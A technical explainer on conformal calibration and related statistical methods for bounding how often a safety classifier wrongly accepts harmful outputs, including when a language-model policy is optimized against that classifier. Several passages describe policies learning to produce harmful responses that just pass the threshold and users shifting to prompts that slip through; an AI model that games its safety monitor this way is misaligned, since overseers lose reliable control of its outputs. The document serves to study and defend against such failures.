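Conformal calibration sets a threshold by ranking scores. Suppose annotators have found 200 harmful outputs, and developers want the classifier to accept at most 5% of harmful outputs. They set the threshold at the tenth-highest score among the 200 and accept only outputs that score higher. If a new harmful output comes from the same distribution and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It is accepted only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201, or about 4.98%. The 5% limit holds at any sample size and however poor the classifier is.

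A variant called conformal risk control can limit false acceptances as a share of all outputs. If a threshold gives k false acceptances among n calibration outputs, developers require (k + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most the target. With 3,000 calibration outputs and a target of 0.1%, the threshold can allow two false acceptances.

These guarantees are averages over possible calibration samples, and the error rate varies from one sample to another. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points in our example with 200 harmful outputs, so an unlucky threshold could easily accept 6.5% of harmful outputs. With 2,000, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore distinguishes controlling the error rate on average from controlling it with high probability, which requires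 a stricter threshold and usually more data.

Both kinds of control require calibration data that match the data in use. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tests this for tool calls, the requests a language model sends to other software. When a threshold set on verbatim attacks was kept fixed, the violation rate on non-verbatim attacks averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. After recalibration, the rate was at most 0.06%. However, the attacks in that test did not adapt to the new threshold.

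### When one recalibration is enough

If the policy's reward is the classifier's score, training doesn't depend on the threshold, so developers can train the policy, freeze it, label a fresh sample of its outputs and then set the threshold by conformal calibration. The guarantee then holds for that policy however far it has moved from π0, and developers need no bound on the sensitivity. The guarantee lapses if they train the policy further or if users' prompts change.

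If the reward is the classifier's verdict, training against the new threshold produces a different policy, and the calibration sample contains only outputs from the old one.

### Performative Risk Control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, address this second case. They leave the classifier unchanged and adjust only its threshold, λ. In our setting, the method starts at λ = 1, where the classifier accepts nothing and false acceptances are impossible. In each round, developers train a policy against the current threshold, label n of its outputs, and look for the lowest new threshold that satisfies

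(false-acceptance rate in the sample at λ) + c + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α

Here α is the target, as a share of all outputs. The confidence width c allows for sampling error. The last term guards against the policy's reaction to the new threshold and grows with the size of the step.

The constant τ must be at least as large as the sensitivity ε, which Li and colleagues define in terms of losses. If two policies are trained against thresholds a distance d apart, their false-acceptance rates under the same classifier and threshold may differ by at most εd. The policies' outputs can otherwise be completely different.

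As an example, let the target be 10% and τ be 0.5. Developers plan for at most 50 rounds and want 90% confidence in all of them together, so they allow each round an error probability of 0.1/50 = 0.002. With 20,000 labels per round, Hoeffding's inequality gives

c = √(ln(2/0.002) / (2 × 20,000)) = 1.3%

If the current threshold is 0.80, the calculation might look like this:

| New threshold | Rate in the sample | Confidence width | Guard | Total |
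|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 0.75 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.71 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 4.4% | 1.3% | 5.0% | 10.7% |

Developers lower the threshold to 0.71, train the policy again and label another 20,000 outputs. Without the guard, they could have kept going until the sample rate reached 8.7%. If that happened at a threshold of 0.58, the policy's reaction could have added 11 percentage points (0.5 × 0.22), for a total of 21%.

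Each step is safe because the sample rate plus c is an upper bound on the new threshold's false-acceptance rate for the old policy, and training against the new threshold can raise that rate by at most ε times the step. The guard covers this increase because τ is at least ε.

Developers choose the threshold after seeing the sample, which would normally require a correction for every candidate threshold. They can avoid that correction here because the total always falls as λ rises. Let λ* be the threshold at which the total would equal α if developers knew the true rate for the old policy. They can choose too low a threshold only if the sample understates the rate at λ* by more than c. The confidence bound therefore needs to hold only at λ*.

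The process stops when the threshold falls by no more than a preset minimum step, Δλ. Li and colleagues prove that, with the chosen overall confidence, the false-acceptance rate stays at or below α in every round, both before and after the policy adapts. The final rate is also at least

α − 2τΔλ − 2c

so the method does not end up needlessly strict. With Δλ = 0.02, the final rate in our example would be between 5.4% and 10%.

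### The credit-default experiments

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit dataset with simulated responses. A logistic regression predicted each applicant's risk of serious delinquency. The bank automatically approved applicants below a cutoff and sent the rest to human reviewers. Applicants who could pass by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 did so, and those already below the cutoff lowered theirs too. An automatic approval counted as an error if the applicant later became seriously delinquent.

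The target was 30% of all applicants, with 2,000 labels per round and 90% confidence. The researchers calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38, which is the share of applicants who became delinquent (0.432) multiplied by the highest density of their predicted risks (3.20). The bound takes this form because moving the cutoff changes the behavior only of applicants near the edge of the group who can pass.

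With τ at 1 or 2, the method almost never failed. The failure rate exceeded the permitted 10% only when τ was somewhere below 0.5, so the calculated sensitivity was probably quite cautious. This caution adds rounds, because a larger τ makes each step smaller.

The targets were lenient. Since 43.2% of applicants became delinquent, a 30% limit allowed the bank to automatically approve 69% of those who did. A second experiment used the full dataset, where 6.4% became delinquent, and assigned each a random cost between 0 and 1. It limited the average of the worst 10% of losses to 0.25, using 10,000 labels per round. Every final threshold stayed within its bounds, but this limit would let the bank wrongly approve 5% of all applicants, or 78% of the delinquent ones. The experiments show that the steps and guard work as intended, but they do not test the method on rare errors.

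### Small steps and rare errors

The guard alone must stay below the target α, so no step can exceed α/τ. With τ = 0.5, that limit is 0.2 for a target of 10% and 0.002 for a target of 0.1%. At the smaller limit, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.7 takes at least 150 rounds, each with a newly trained policy. To exclude a rate above 0.1% in all 150 rounds with 90% confidence, developers would need about 7,300 labels per round, or 1.1 million in total, even if every sample were clean. The true requirement is higher, because the guard and the sampling error must fit within the target together, and these figures allow each of them the whole target.

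Sensitivity can also be smaller when errors are rare. In the credit data, reducing the share of delinquent applicants from 43.2% to 6.4% lowered the bound from 1.38 to 0.205. But developers cannot assume that harmful outputs will stay rare once they optimize the policy.

An ε of 0.5 is plausible for a policy strongly optimized for the classifier's verdict. Suppose that the highest-scoring response is harmful on 10% of prompts, with those scores spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 lets the harmful response pass on another 0.5% of all prompts, and the policy learns to give it, so ε is at least about 0.5. If those scores were all 0.7, the false-acceptance rate would jump when the threshold crossed 0.7, and no finite τ would be large enough.

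Li and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting a threshold may achieve less than retraining the whole model, and that the method sometimes returns only the starting threshold. For a safety classifier, that starting threshold would block everything.

### Coverage at performative equilibrium

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) allows developers to retrain the classifier itself. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single verdict. For a safety classifier, the set could be "acceptable", "harmful" or both, and developers could release only outputs whose set contains "acceptable" alone. The set covers an output if it contains the true label. Every false acceptance is a failure of coverage, so if coverage is at least 1 − α, false acceptances make up at most α of all outputs.

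Mahrous and Di Pietro want coverage to hold on D(θ*), where θ* is a performatively stable classifier. They measure sensitivity in total variation:

total variation between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ L × (distance between θ and θ′)

Suppose retraining has produced a classifier θ at a distance r from θ*. Developers train a policy against θ, label a fresh sample of its outputs, and calibrate. The proof that coverage carries over to equilibrium takes two steps:

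1. On new outputs from D(θ), the sets have coverage of at least 1 − α, by the ranking argument.
2. Coverage is an event, so its probability changes by at most the total variation when D(θ*) replaces D(θ). This is at most Lr.

Coverage on D(θ*) is therefore at least 1 − α − Lr. With α = 10%, L = 0.5 and r = 0.04, at most 12% of the sets miss the true label.

This result is correct, but it describes an unusual situation in which the sets come from θ and the outputs come from a policy trained against θ*. If developers keep using θ and its policy, the outputs come from D(θ), and coverage is at least 1 − α without any condition on L.

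A more general lemma in the same work is more useful in practice. If developers calibrate a new classifier on the previous policy's outputs, its coverage after the policy adapts is at least 1 − α minus the total variation between the two policies' data. When the two classifiers are a distance d apart, the loss in coverage is at most Ld. This allowance plays the same role as the guard in Performative Risk Control.

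Li and colleagues' method, Performative Risk Control, can limit how often prediction sets miss the true label if that loss changes smoothly enough with the threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro argue that the method does not provide coverage for prediction sets, but Li and colleagues include this loss among their examples.

### Two environments that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that when L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both coverage at equilibrium and informative sets in every environment. Their proof uses two environments that are almost impossible to distinguish but have opposite equilibria.

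In each environment, a model predicts the probability θ that a label is 1. In the first, the true probability is slightly higher than the prediction, θ + e, up to a maximum of 1 − e. In the second, it is slightly lower, θ − e, down to a minimum of e. Both have L = 1, because the true probability changes by at most as much as the prediction does. Retraining with squared loss sets the next prediction to the true probability, so predictions gradually rise to 1 − e in the first environment and fall to e in the second.

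With a budget of n = 10,000 labels, let e be 0.5/n, or 0.00005. If the prediction is 50%, the label is 1 with probability 50.005% in the first environment and 49.995% in the second. At other predictions, 10,000 labels are also too few to tell the environments apart reliably. At equilibrium, though, the label is almost always 1 in the first environment and almost always 0 in the second. The only set that is safe in both is {0, 1}, which gives no information about the label. Collecting more labels does not help, because for any budget there is a smaller e that makes the environments just as hard to distinguish.

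### The sample cost below the threshold

When L is below 1, feedback magnifies errors by a limited amount. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's example, the label is 1 with probability a + Lθ. Setting this equal to θ gives the equilibrium:

θ* = a/(1 − L)

An error of δ in estimating a becomes an error of δ/(1 − L) in the equilibrium. With L = 0.9, one percentage point becomes ten. Since n labels determine a only to within about 1/√n, the error in coverage at equilibrium is on the order of

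1 / ((1 − L)√n)

To keep this error fixed as L increases, n must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, this requires 4 times as many labels at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro call this factor the "price of performativity".

They checked the scaling in simulations where the outcome followed a normal distribution with mean 0.3 + Lθ. For eight values of L from 0 to 0.7, they looked for the smallest sample that kept the extra coverage failures below 2 percentage points. The results fitted

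n* ≈ 107/(1 − L)² + 97

with an R² of 0.948. The sample sizes they tested were widely spaced, so the fit is approximate.

| L | 1/(1 − L)² | Fitted sample size | Relative to L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 204 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 525 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 1,286 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 (extrapolated) | 100 | 10,797 | 53 |

The increase is smaller than the theoretical factor because of the constant 97, which matters less as L approaches 1.

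Other simulations tested the transfer result and the impossibility proof. Coverage depended mainly on the product Lr, as predicted. When this product was 0.3 or less, coverage for different values of L differed by at most 3 percentage points and stayed above the theoretical bound. In the two-environment example with L = 1, the method failed in every run at n = 100 and at n of 5,000 or more. It failed less often in between, in 74% of runs at n = 500. In the larger samples, it nearly always failed by returning the full set. Mahrous and Di Pietro say the environments are easier to distinguish in small samples, but this does not explain why every run failed at n = 100.

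They also simulated strategic borrowers using the same public credit data as Li and colleagues. When intervals were calibrated on the borrowers' original records, coverage fell well below the 90% target as manipulation increased. When they retrained the model and recalibrated on new data, coverage stayed near 90%, but the intervals were much wider under strong manipulation. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from retraining, because it compared this approach only with calibration on old data. Recalibrating with fresh labels would have restored coverage for whichever model the bank kept using, even without retraining.

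### The units of L

Whether L is above or below the threshold of 1 depends on how developers measure the distance between classifiers. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's lending example, L equals the effect of a loan on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of applicants' credit scores. If a loan changes the probability by 0.5 and the density peaks at 4 on a scale from 0 to 1, L is 2. If the bank reports the same scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the peak density falls to 0.04 and L falls to 0.02, although no borrower behaves differently.

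The transfer result is unaffected, because the distance r becomes 100 times larger when L becomes 100 times smaller. But the threshold of 1 and the factor 1/(1 − L)² are meaningful only in particular units. In both proofs, retraining sets the prediction to the average outcome, so it can multiply the distance between two predictions by a factor of L. This factor has no units and determines how much feedback magnifies errors.

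Mahrous and Di Pietro also claim that retraining on a finite list of predictors converges whenever L is below 1, given a condition on the loss. Their proof shows that retraining reaches the stable predictor once the current predictor is close enough to it. Farther away, they assert that the excess loss falls by at least a constant amount each round, but do not derive this from their assumptions.

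The claim can fail when the only possible predictions are 0, 1/2 and 1. Suppose a prediction of 0 makes the outcome 1, a prediction of 1 makes it 0, and a prediction of 1/2 makes it a fair coin toss. With squared loss, 1/2 is stable, but retraining that starts from 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If we define the distance between two predictions as twice their difference, L is only 1/2, and the condition on the loss also holds. If the process stops at 0, every calibration label is 1. Depending on the conformal score, the resulting set can be {1}, which would cover only half the outcomes at the stable prediction of 1/2.

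Their second algorithm, for models with continuous parameters, assumes that Lβ/γ is below 1. This resembles the condition that Perdomo and colleagues proved, ε below γ/β, but replaces a Wasserstein sensitivity with one in total variation. The two are not interchangeable, because moving a small share of the data a long way produces a small total variation and a large Wasserstein distance. A valid condition in total variation is

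2GL/γ < 1

where G is the largest gradient of the loss at any data point. In the earlier example of a logistic safety classifier, 2G was 1.76 and γ was 0.1, so L would have to be below 0.057. A KL penalty with η = 0.15 limits L to 0.83 in that example, which is below 1 but about 15 times too large.

### The cost of approaching equilibrium

Even when retraining converges, it takes many policies to get close to equilibrium. Mahrous and Di Pietro's second algorithm first retrains for a number of rounds to reduce the effect of the starting point. It then averages the classifiers from an equal number of further rounds and collects a final calibration sample. For a safety classifier, each round requires another optimized policy and new human labels.

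Suppose developers have a budget of 10,000 labels. If each round of retraining halves the distance to equilibrium, the algorithm uses 29 batches of 344 labels. If each round removes a tenth of the distance, it uses 177 batches of 56 labels.

These batches are also too small for a strict target. Conformal calibration needs at least 999 outputs in the final sample to guarantee 99.9% coverage without returning the full set. Developers could spend more of the labeling budget on the last round, but the earlier rounds would then have fewer labels and leave the classifier farther from equilibrium. Weighted calibration, which reuses labels from an earlier policy, could reduce the number of new labels needed.

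### Unknown sensitivity and missing equilibria

Performative Risk Control needs a bound on ε but not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues suggest choosing a high enough τ from knowledge of the problem. Developers can also check τ after each round without extra labels. In the earlier example, the sample rate at a threshold of 0.71 was 4.1% on the old policy's outputs. If it is 6.8% on the new policy's outputs, the reaction was 2.7 percentage points for a step of 0.09, or 0.3 per unit, which is below the assumed 0.5. But this check comes after the policy has adapted, and the next threshold might be the first to reward a new kind of harmful response. Safety developers can at least train and test each policy before releasing it, so a step that is too large need not harm users.

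Hardt's method estimates feedback from two rounds of retraining. It can be extended to feedback that differs between inputs, by comparing successive predictions for each input separately. Performative Risk Control guards only against shifts caused by the threshold, so developers would need a separate allowance for outside changes of the kind studied in *Partially Performative Prediction*, such as changes in users' prompts.

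Some feedback loops have no stable classifier, as in the earlier example where the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing at random among several models. In the example, a model that predicts 0.499 half the time and 0.5 the other half has an average squared loss of about 0.2505. The best single prediction on the same outcomes would have a loss of 0.25, so retraining on them could reduce the loss by only about 0.0005.

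Farina and Perdomo prove that, if the loss is convex, such a mixture always exists and developers can find it without any limit on the sensitivity. This takes on the order of d log(1/Δ) deployments for a model with d parameters and an allowed shortfall of Δ, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. With Δ = 0.01, that is about 14 deployments for three parameters and 4,600 for a logistic regression on 1,000 features. Deploying 4,600 times would be impractical if each deployment required training another policy. The mixture may also have a high false-acceptance rate, so developers would still have to calibrate it on outputs from its own policies.

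Another option is to adjust the threshold continually as errors occur. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a method of this type, Conformal Decision Theory, which limits the long-run average risk without assumptions about the distribution. In a simple version, developers raise the threshold by s(1 − α) after each false acceptance and lower it by sα after every other output. Over T outputs, the total change in the threshold is therefore

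s × (number of false acceptances − αT)

The threshold can never exceed 1 + s, because above 1 the classifier accepts nothing and the threshold can only fall. If it starts between 0 and 1, the false-acceptance rate over the T outputs is at most

α + (1 + s)/(sT)

With α = 0.1%, s = 0.05 and T = 100,000, the limit is 0.121% of all outputs, even if developers retrain the policy after every output.

Developers have to label every accepted output promptly, and if they do this in deployment, users see the false acceptances first. The method can also block a great many acceptable outputs. About six false acceptances in a row would raise the threshold from 0.7 to 1, and the threshold would then take about 6,000 outputs without a false acceptance to return to 0.7.

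## Can data from a safe policy certify an optimized one?

Recalibrating on fresh outputs requires new human labels for every new policy. Developers can sometimes reuse existing labels by weighting each one by its output's probability under the optimized policy π divided by that output's probability under the reference policy π0.

### Reweighting old labels

Statisticians call this importance weighting. The weight of each labelled output is its likelihood ratio, w. To estimate the share of all π's outputs that are false acceptances, developers add up the weights of the false acceptances and divide by the number of labelled outputs.

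Suppose the classifier accepted 10 harmful outputs among 10,000 outputs of π0. Nine of them have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 40. The estimated rate under π is then 44.5/10,000, or 0.45%, compared with 0.10% under π0. The output with a weight of 40 accounts for 90% of this estimate. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.045%, and developers would have concluded that training had made false acceptances rarer.

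The labels must be true. If a second classifier supplies them, reweighting only estimates how often the two classifiers disagree under π. When developers retrain the classifier, they can run the new version on the old outputs and reuse the true labels, as long as they didn't train it on those outputs.

### Weighted conformal prediction

A reweighted estimate is correct on average but has no guarantee for finite samples. Tibshirani and colleagues provided one in 2019 by adding weights to conformal calibration. Fannjiang and colleagues describe and extend this method, called weighted conformal prediction.

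In the earlier example of ordinary conformal calibration, with 200 harmful outputs and a 5% limit on the share accepted, developers could set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Nine outputs score above it, and adding the new output makes 10 of 201, just under the 5% limit.

The weighted version replaces these counts with weights. The new output and the harmful calibration outputs above the threshold may together carry at most 5% of the total weight. Suppose the 200 calibration weights add to 200, but the ten highest-scoring outputs each have a weight of 6, as does the new output. The limit is then 5% of 206, or 10.3. The new output takes 6, leaving 4.3, which is less than the weight of any one of the top ten. The threshold therefore rises from the tenth-highest score to the highest.

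A new output with a weight above 10.5 exceeds the 5% limit by itself, so the procedure has to block it whatever its score. This is how weighted conformal prediction handles outputs that π0 almost never produced.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so developers do not need to know how often π produces harmful outputs. They can therefore limit the share of harmful outputs that the classifier accepts, which the divergence bounds could not do.

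### When the labelled data shaped the new policy

Weighted conformal prediction requires the labelled data to be independent of the new policy. They are not independent if developers trained the classifier on the same labels and then trained the policy against the classifier. Fannjiang and colleagues' feedback covariate shift covers this case.

The ranking argument depends on how likely each of the n + 1 outputs was to be the new one. Suppose labelled output number 7 had been the new one. The actual new output would then have taken its place in the training data, so the classifier and the policy trained against it would have been slightly different. The correct weight for output 7 uses the probability that this hypothetical policy, rather than the actual one, gives to it.

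Each labelled output therefore needs its own hypothetical policy. The new output's label is also unknown, so developers must repeat the calculation for every label it could have. With 3,000 labelled outputs, one new output and two possible labels, they would have to train 6,002 classifiers and policies, which is infeasible for language models.

The calculation is manageable for some simple models. In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients, each prediction is a linear function of the unknown label. In one experiment by Fannjiang and colleagues, with 96 training points and 111 candidate labels, this linearity reduced the number of models to fit from 10,767 to 97.

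Data splitting avoids the problem. Developers train the classifier on one part of the labelled data and keep the rest for calibration. The classifier and the policy then depend only on the first part, so the calibration data are independent of both, and the ordinary weights are correct. However, splitting leaves fewer labels for training the classifier.

### The protein experiments

To test coverage, researchers need the true label of every design that an optimized model might propose. Fannjiang and colleagues found these labels in another team's data on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. That team had made all 2^13 = 8,192 combinations of the two and measured how brightly each glowed at a red and a blue wavelength.

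In each trial, the researchers drew 96, 192 or 384 proteins at random and fitted a ridge regression to their measured brightness, with simulated measurement noise. They then drew one new protein with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), for λ = 0, 2, 4 and 6. This is the exponential tilt that a KL penalty produces, with λ = 1/η. At λ = 6, a protein is about 400 times as likely to be drawn as one whose predicted brightness is 1 lower.

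For each new protein, the researchers calculated an interval meant to contain its measured brightness 90% of the time. They ran 2,000 trials for each combination of λ and sample size. For blue fluorescence, coverage stayed close to 90% and never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary.

The intervals became wider as optimization increased and narrower with more training data. Under strong optimization (λ = 4 with 96 training proteins, or λ = 6 with 96 or 192), many intervals were useless because they contained the entire range of brightness in the dataset. The guarantee still held, but only because the intervals were so wide.

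Fannjiang and colleagues also tried the ordinary weights, which ignore the influence of the training data on the design. These have no guarantee here, but they tended to give intervals that were too wide. The two kinds of weights gave more similar intervals when optimization was weak or the training set was large, because replacing one data point then changed the design distribution less.

A second experiment used data splitting on designs for the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The label was how well a shell packaged its genetic contents. The experiment had more than 8.5 million labelled sequences and used 10,000 for calibration. Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ from 1 to 7. Up to λ = 4, almost every design received a finite set of plausible values. At λ = 7, more than 17% received an infinite set, because their weights were too large for the calibration data to support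 any conclusion.

The intervals can also show when more optimization stops being worthwhile. For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but beyond λ = 2 the intervals became less likely to lie entirely above the brightness of an existing parent protein. Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using such trade-offs to choose λ. But choosing a policy after looking at its intervals makes the policy depend on the data again, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

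### Conformal Policy Control

Safety developers face the same problem when they choose how strongly to optimize. Suppose they train 20 policies and want to deploy one with a false-acceptance rate of at most 1% of all outputs, but the true rate is 1.5% for every policy. If the reweighted estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, there is a 97% chance that at least one of these unsafe policies will appear to meet the target.

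*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice part of the calibration. The method starts with a safe policy π0 and an optimized policy π, which developers may have trained in any way, and finds a policy between the two. For a safety classifier, the loss would be 1 for a false acceptance and 0 for any other output. The classifier and its threshold stay fixed, unlike in Performative Risk Control, where developers adjust the threshold.

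The first step is to clip the likelihood ratio at a limit β:

π_β(y | x) ∝ min(π(y | x), β × π0(y | x))

A very small β gives π0, and a very large one gives π. In the example of the harmful response, training made it 500 times as likely, raising its share of outputs from 0.01% to 5%. Suppose training made no other response more than 10 times as likely. Clipping at β = 10 then reduces the harmful share to 0.1% and leaves the other 95% unchanged. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 makes the harmful share 0.105%.

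The second step is to choose β. Developers start with the smallest value and work upward, reweighting the calibration data for each clipped policy. With calibration data from π0 alone, a value passes if

(total weight of false acceptances + w_max) / (total weight of all outputs + w_max) ≤ α

where α is the target and w_max is the largest weight that a new output could have. Adding w_max to the numerator treats the unseen output as a false acceptance with the largest possible weight. The search stops at the first β that fails, and developers use the last one that passed.

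The direction of the search matters because the estimated risk can rise, fall and rise again as β increases. A search that started from the aggressive end could stop at a value that passed by luck, even if some safer values would fail. In a synthetic test with losses that rise and fall in this way, Prinster and colleagues found that standard conformal risk control exceeded its target risk, while the safe-to-aggressive search did not.

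The last step is to draw responses from the clipped policy. Developers do not have to calculate its probabilities. They can draw a response from π and keep it with probability

min(1, β × π0(y | x) / π(y | x))

and draw again if they reject it. In the example, this rejection sampling keeps the harmful response 2% of the time and every other response always, so it keeps 95.1% of draws overall. When β is small, it is more efficient to draw from π0 and keep each response with probability min(1, w/β). Developers can change the target later without retraining either policy, although a stricter target may require more draws per response.

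### What the theorem guarantees

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the chosen policy is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × s

where B is the largest possible loss and s measures stability. It is the average relative change in the chosen β when one calibration output replaces another.

The theorem assumes that π0 already meets the target, that every policy can produce any output the others can, and that at least one β passes the test. If none does, the method falls back on π0. Developers must also know the exact weights, and the policy must change smoothly with β. Clipping guarantees this smoothness because doubling β changes any output's probability by at most a factor of two. The method assumes nothing about how harm depends on the response.

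The stability term is a serious problem when the target error rate is low. With a target of 20% and s = 1%, the bound is 20.8%. With a target of 0.1% and the same s, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the target.

A calibration sample with no false acceptances also allows only limited optimization. If its n outputs have an average weight of 1, the largest weight the test permits is nα/(1 − α).

| Outputs of π0 with no false acceptance | Largest weight if α = 0.1% | Largest weight if α = 1% |
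|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 101 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,010 |

Best-of-n selection makes any response at most n times as probable as it was under the safe policy. If 3,000 outputs from the safe policy contain no failures and the target failure rate is 0.1%, they allow about as much optimization as best-of-3. This guarantee holds on average. A guarantee with 95% confidence would allow probability ratios only a third as large.

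If the 3,000 outputs include one false acceptance, and it has the largest weight, the permitted weight at α = 0.1% falls from 3.0 to 1.5. Replacing a single output can therefore halve the permitted amount of optimization, and the stability term grows with such changes.

A small permitted weight is especially restrictive for long responses, because small changes in each token's probability multiply. Suppose nearly all of π's responses belong to a set that π0 produces once in 150 outputs. A policy with a maximum weight of 3 can produce responses from this set at most 2% of the time, so it would behave mostly like π0. If π0 can never produce a response, clipping reduces that response's probability to zero, which is safe but means the method cannot certify entirely new behavior.

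### Tests that regulate a policy

Prinster and colleagues tested Conformal Policy Control in three simulated settings where a policy chose what to try next.

The first was active learning, in which a model selects its own training data. A Gaussian process, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, selected records from datasets on robot-arm motion, airfoil noise and healthcare use, favoring those with uncertain predictions. This led directly to violations because the researchers had defined unusual records as likely to be infeasible. The method kept the violation rate at its 20% target while the model's test error fell, in some cases to a lower level than without control.

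The second setting imitated protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, which a synthetic function scored. Many possible sequences were infeasible. In each round the researchers scored the model's proposals and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring ones. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. With control, the share followed the chosen target, and the scores still improved. Targets above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

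The third test applied a standard optimization method to a two-dimensional problem with hidden constraints, at three sampling temperatures. Without control, the method's violation rate was well above 40% at each temperature. With control and a target of 40%, the rate stayed well below the target, and the best solutions were about as good or better.

These results show that developers can limit a policy's violations by setting a target rate directly, instead of tuning a penalty until the rate looks acceptable. But violation rates of 20% to 60% are hundreds of times higher than a reasonable target for harmful responses. Labelling was also free, because a formula gave the true label of every proposal. None of the tests used a policy trained to exploit a learned safety classifier.

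The experiments also used approximate weights, which the theorem does not cover. After several rounds, the calibration data come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier data. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every order in which the outputs could have appeared, or about 2.4 × 10^18 orders for 20 outputs. Prinster and colleagues instead treated all the earlier policies as a single mixture and estimated w_max from samples.

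### A test that filters claims

Prinster and colleagues' medical experiment uses a fixed set of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions, so it involves no change of policy. GPT-4o had divided the answers into separate claims, and annotations recorded whether each claim agreed with a reference answer. The researchers removed claims with a confidence score below a threshold to limit the false discovery rate, which is the share of the remaining claims that are false.

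Raising the threshold can increase this rate. If an answer contains three true claims and one false one, 25% of its claims are false. If a higher threshold removes two of the true claims, the rate rises to 50%. Standard conformal risk control requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes stricter, so its guarantee does not apply.

The researchers searched from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, as they do for β. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average false discovery rate stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more. These results support the search procedure but provide no evidence about reweighting or optimized policies, since the calibration and test answers came from the same source.

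### From averages to a single calibration sample

The guarantee of Conformal Policy Control holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one set. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, measured how much this matters in a simulated regression problem with a shift in the inputs. They set each threshold from 200 calibration points, with a target error rate of 10%. Over 10,000 trials, a weighted method with an average guarantee had a mean error rate of 9.5%, which is within the target, but the chosen threshold had a true error rate above 10% in 42.8% of the trials.

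Their own method repeatedly assigns random weights to the calibration points, multiplies them by the likelihood ratios, and recalculates the error rate. It then chooses the least strict threshold that meets the target in 95% of these recalculations. With this method, the true error rate exceeded 10% in 5.0% of trials, although the prediction intervals were 22% wider. The method solves the problem for a given shift, but not for a policy that developers choose using the calibration data.

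Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address that choice in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*. They point out that the original method's guarantee holds only on average, and that no theorem connects the method's approximate weights to the exact ones.

To approximate the weights, they make a table with a row for each policy and a column for each output. Each cell contains the probability that the policy gave to the output. They then rescale the rows and columns until each sums to 1. This procedure, called the Sinkhorn algorithm, avoids summing over all possible orders.

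To choose a policy safely, developers estimate the most that the reweighted risk could understate the true risk for any candidate. They add this margin to every candidate's reweighted risk and keep only the candidates that still meet the target. If none do, they deploy a known safe policy. Because the margin covers the worst underestimate among all the candidates, they may choose any candidate that passes.

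The probability of deploying a policy above the target is then at most a chosen level δ, but this is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data. The proof also requires a fixed, finite list of candidate policies, and every possible action must have a probability above some positive minimum. That is reasonable for choosing among a few treatments, but hardly for language-model responses hundreds of tokens long.

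Guo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Risk | Target | Permitted failure rate δ | Did the data influence later policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | share of cancers missed | 4% | 10% | yes |
| Stock investment | probability of choosing the worst option | 10% | 10% | yes |
| SafetyBench questions | share of answered questions that are wrong | 10% | 20% | no |

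The method had the lowest risk on all three and met the targets as often as required. For SafetyBench, a set of safety questions that the model could decline to answer, the researchers used a fixed series of fine-tuning checkpoints, which created a large shift but no feedback. They also repeated the medical-claims test with 1,000 splits, again with no shift. In that test, the method of Prinster and colleagues was less strict but did not meet the target with high probability on individual splits. So only the two smaller tasks tested high-probability control under feedback.

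### Changes in prompts and estimated weights

Importance weighting for a policy assumes that users keep sending the same mix of prompts. Suppose false acceptances make up 0.05% of outputs on ordinary prompts and 5% on risky ones, and 1% of prompts are risky, so the overall rate is 0.10%. If the risky share rises to 10%, perhaps because people discover that certain requests work, the overall rate becomes 0.55%. The policy has not changed, so its likelihood ratios are still 1 and the reweighted estimate stays at 0.10%. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that a shift in prompts may require recalibration.

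Developers could include the prompts in the weights, but no formula gives the probability that a user will send a particular prompt. They would have to estimate the ratio, for example by training a second classifier to distinguish old prompts from new ones. They would face a similar problem if they could sample from a policy but not see its probabilities.

Lou and Luo prove a bound on what these estimates cost. Apart from sampling error, the error rate can exceed the target by at most

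(average error in the weights) × (half the range of error rates across inputs) + (effect of any change in the labels themselves)

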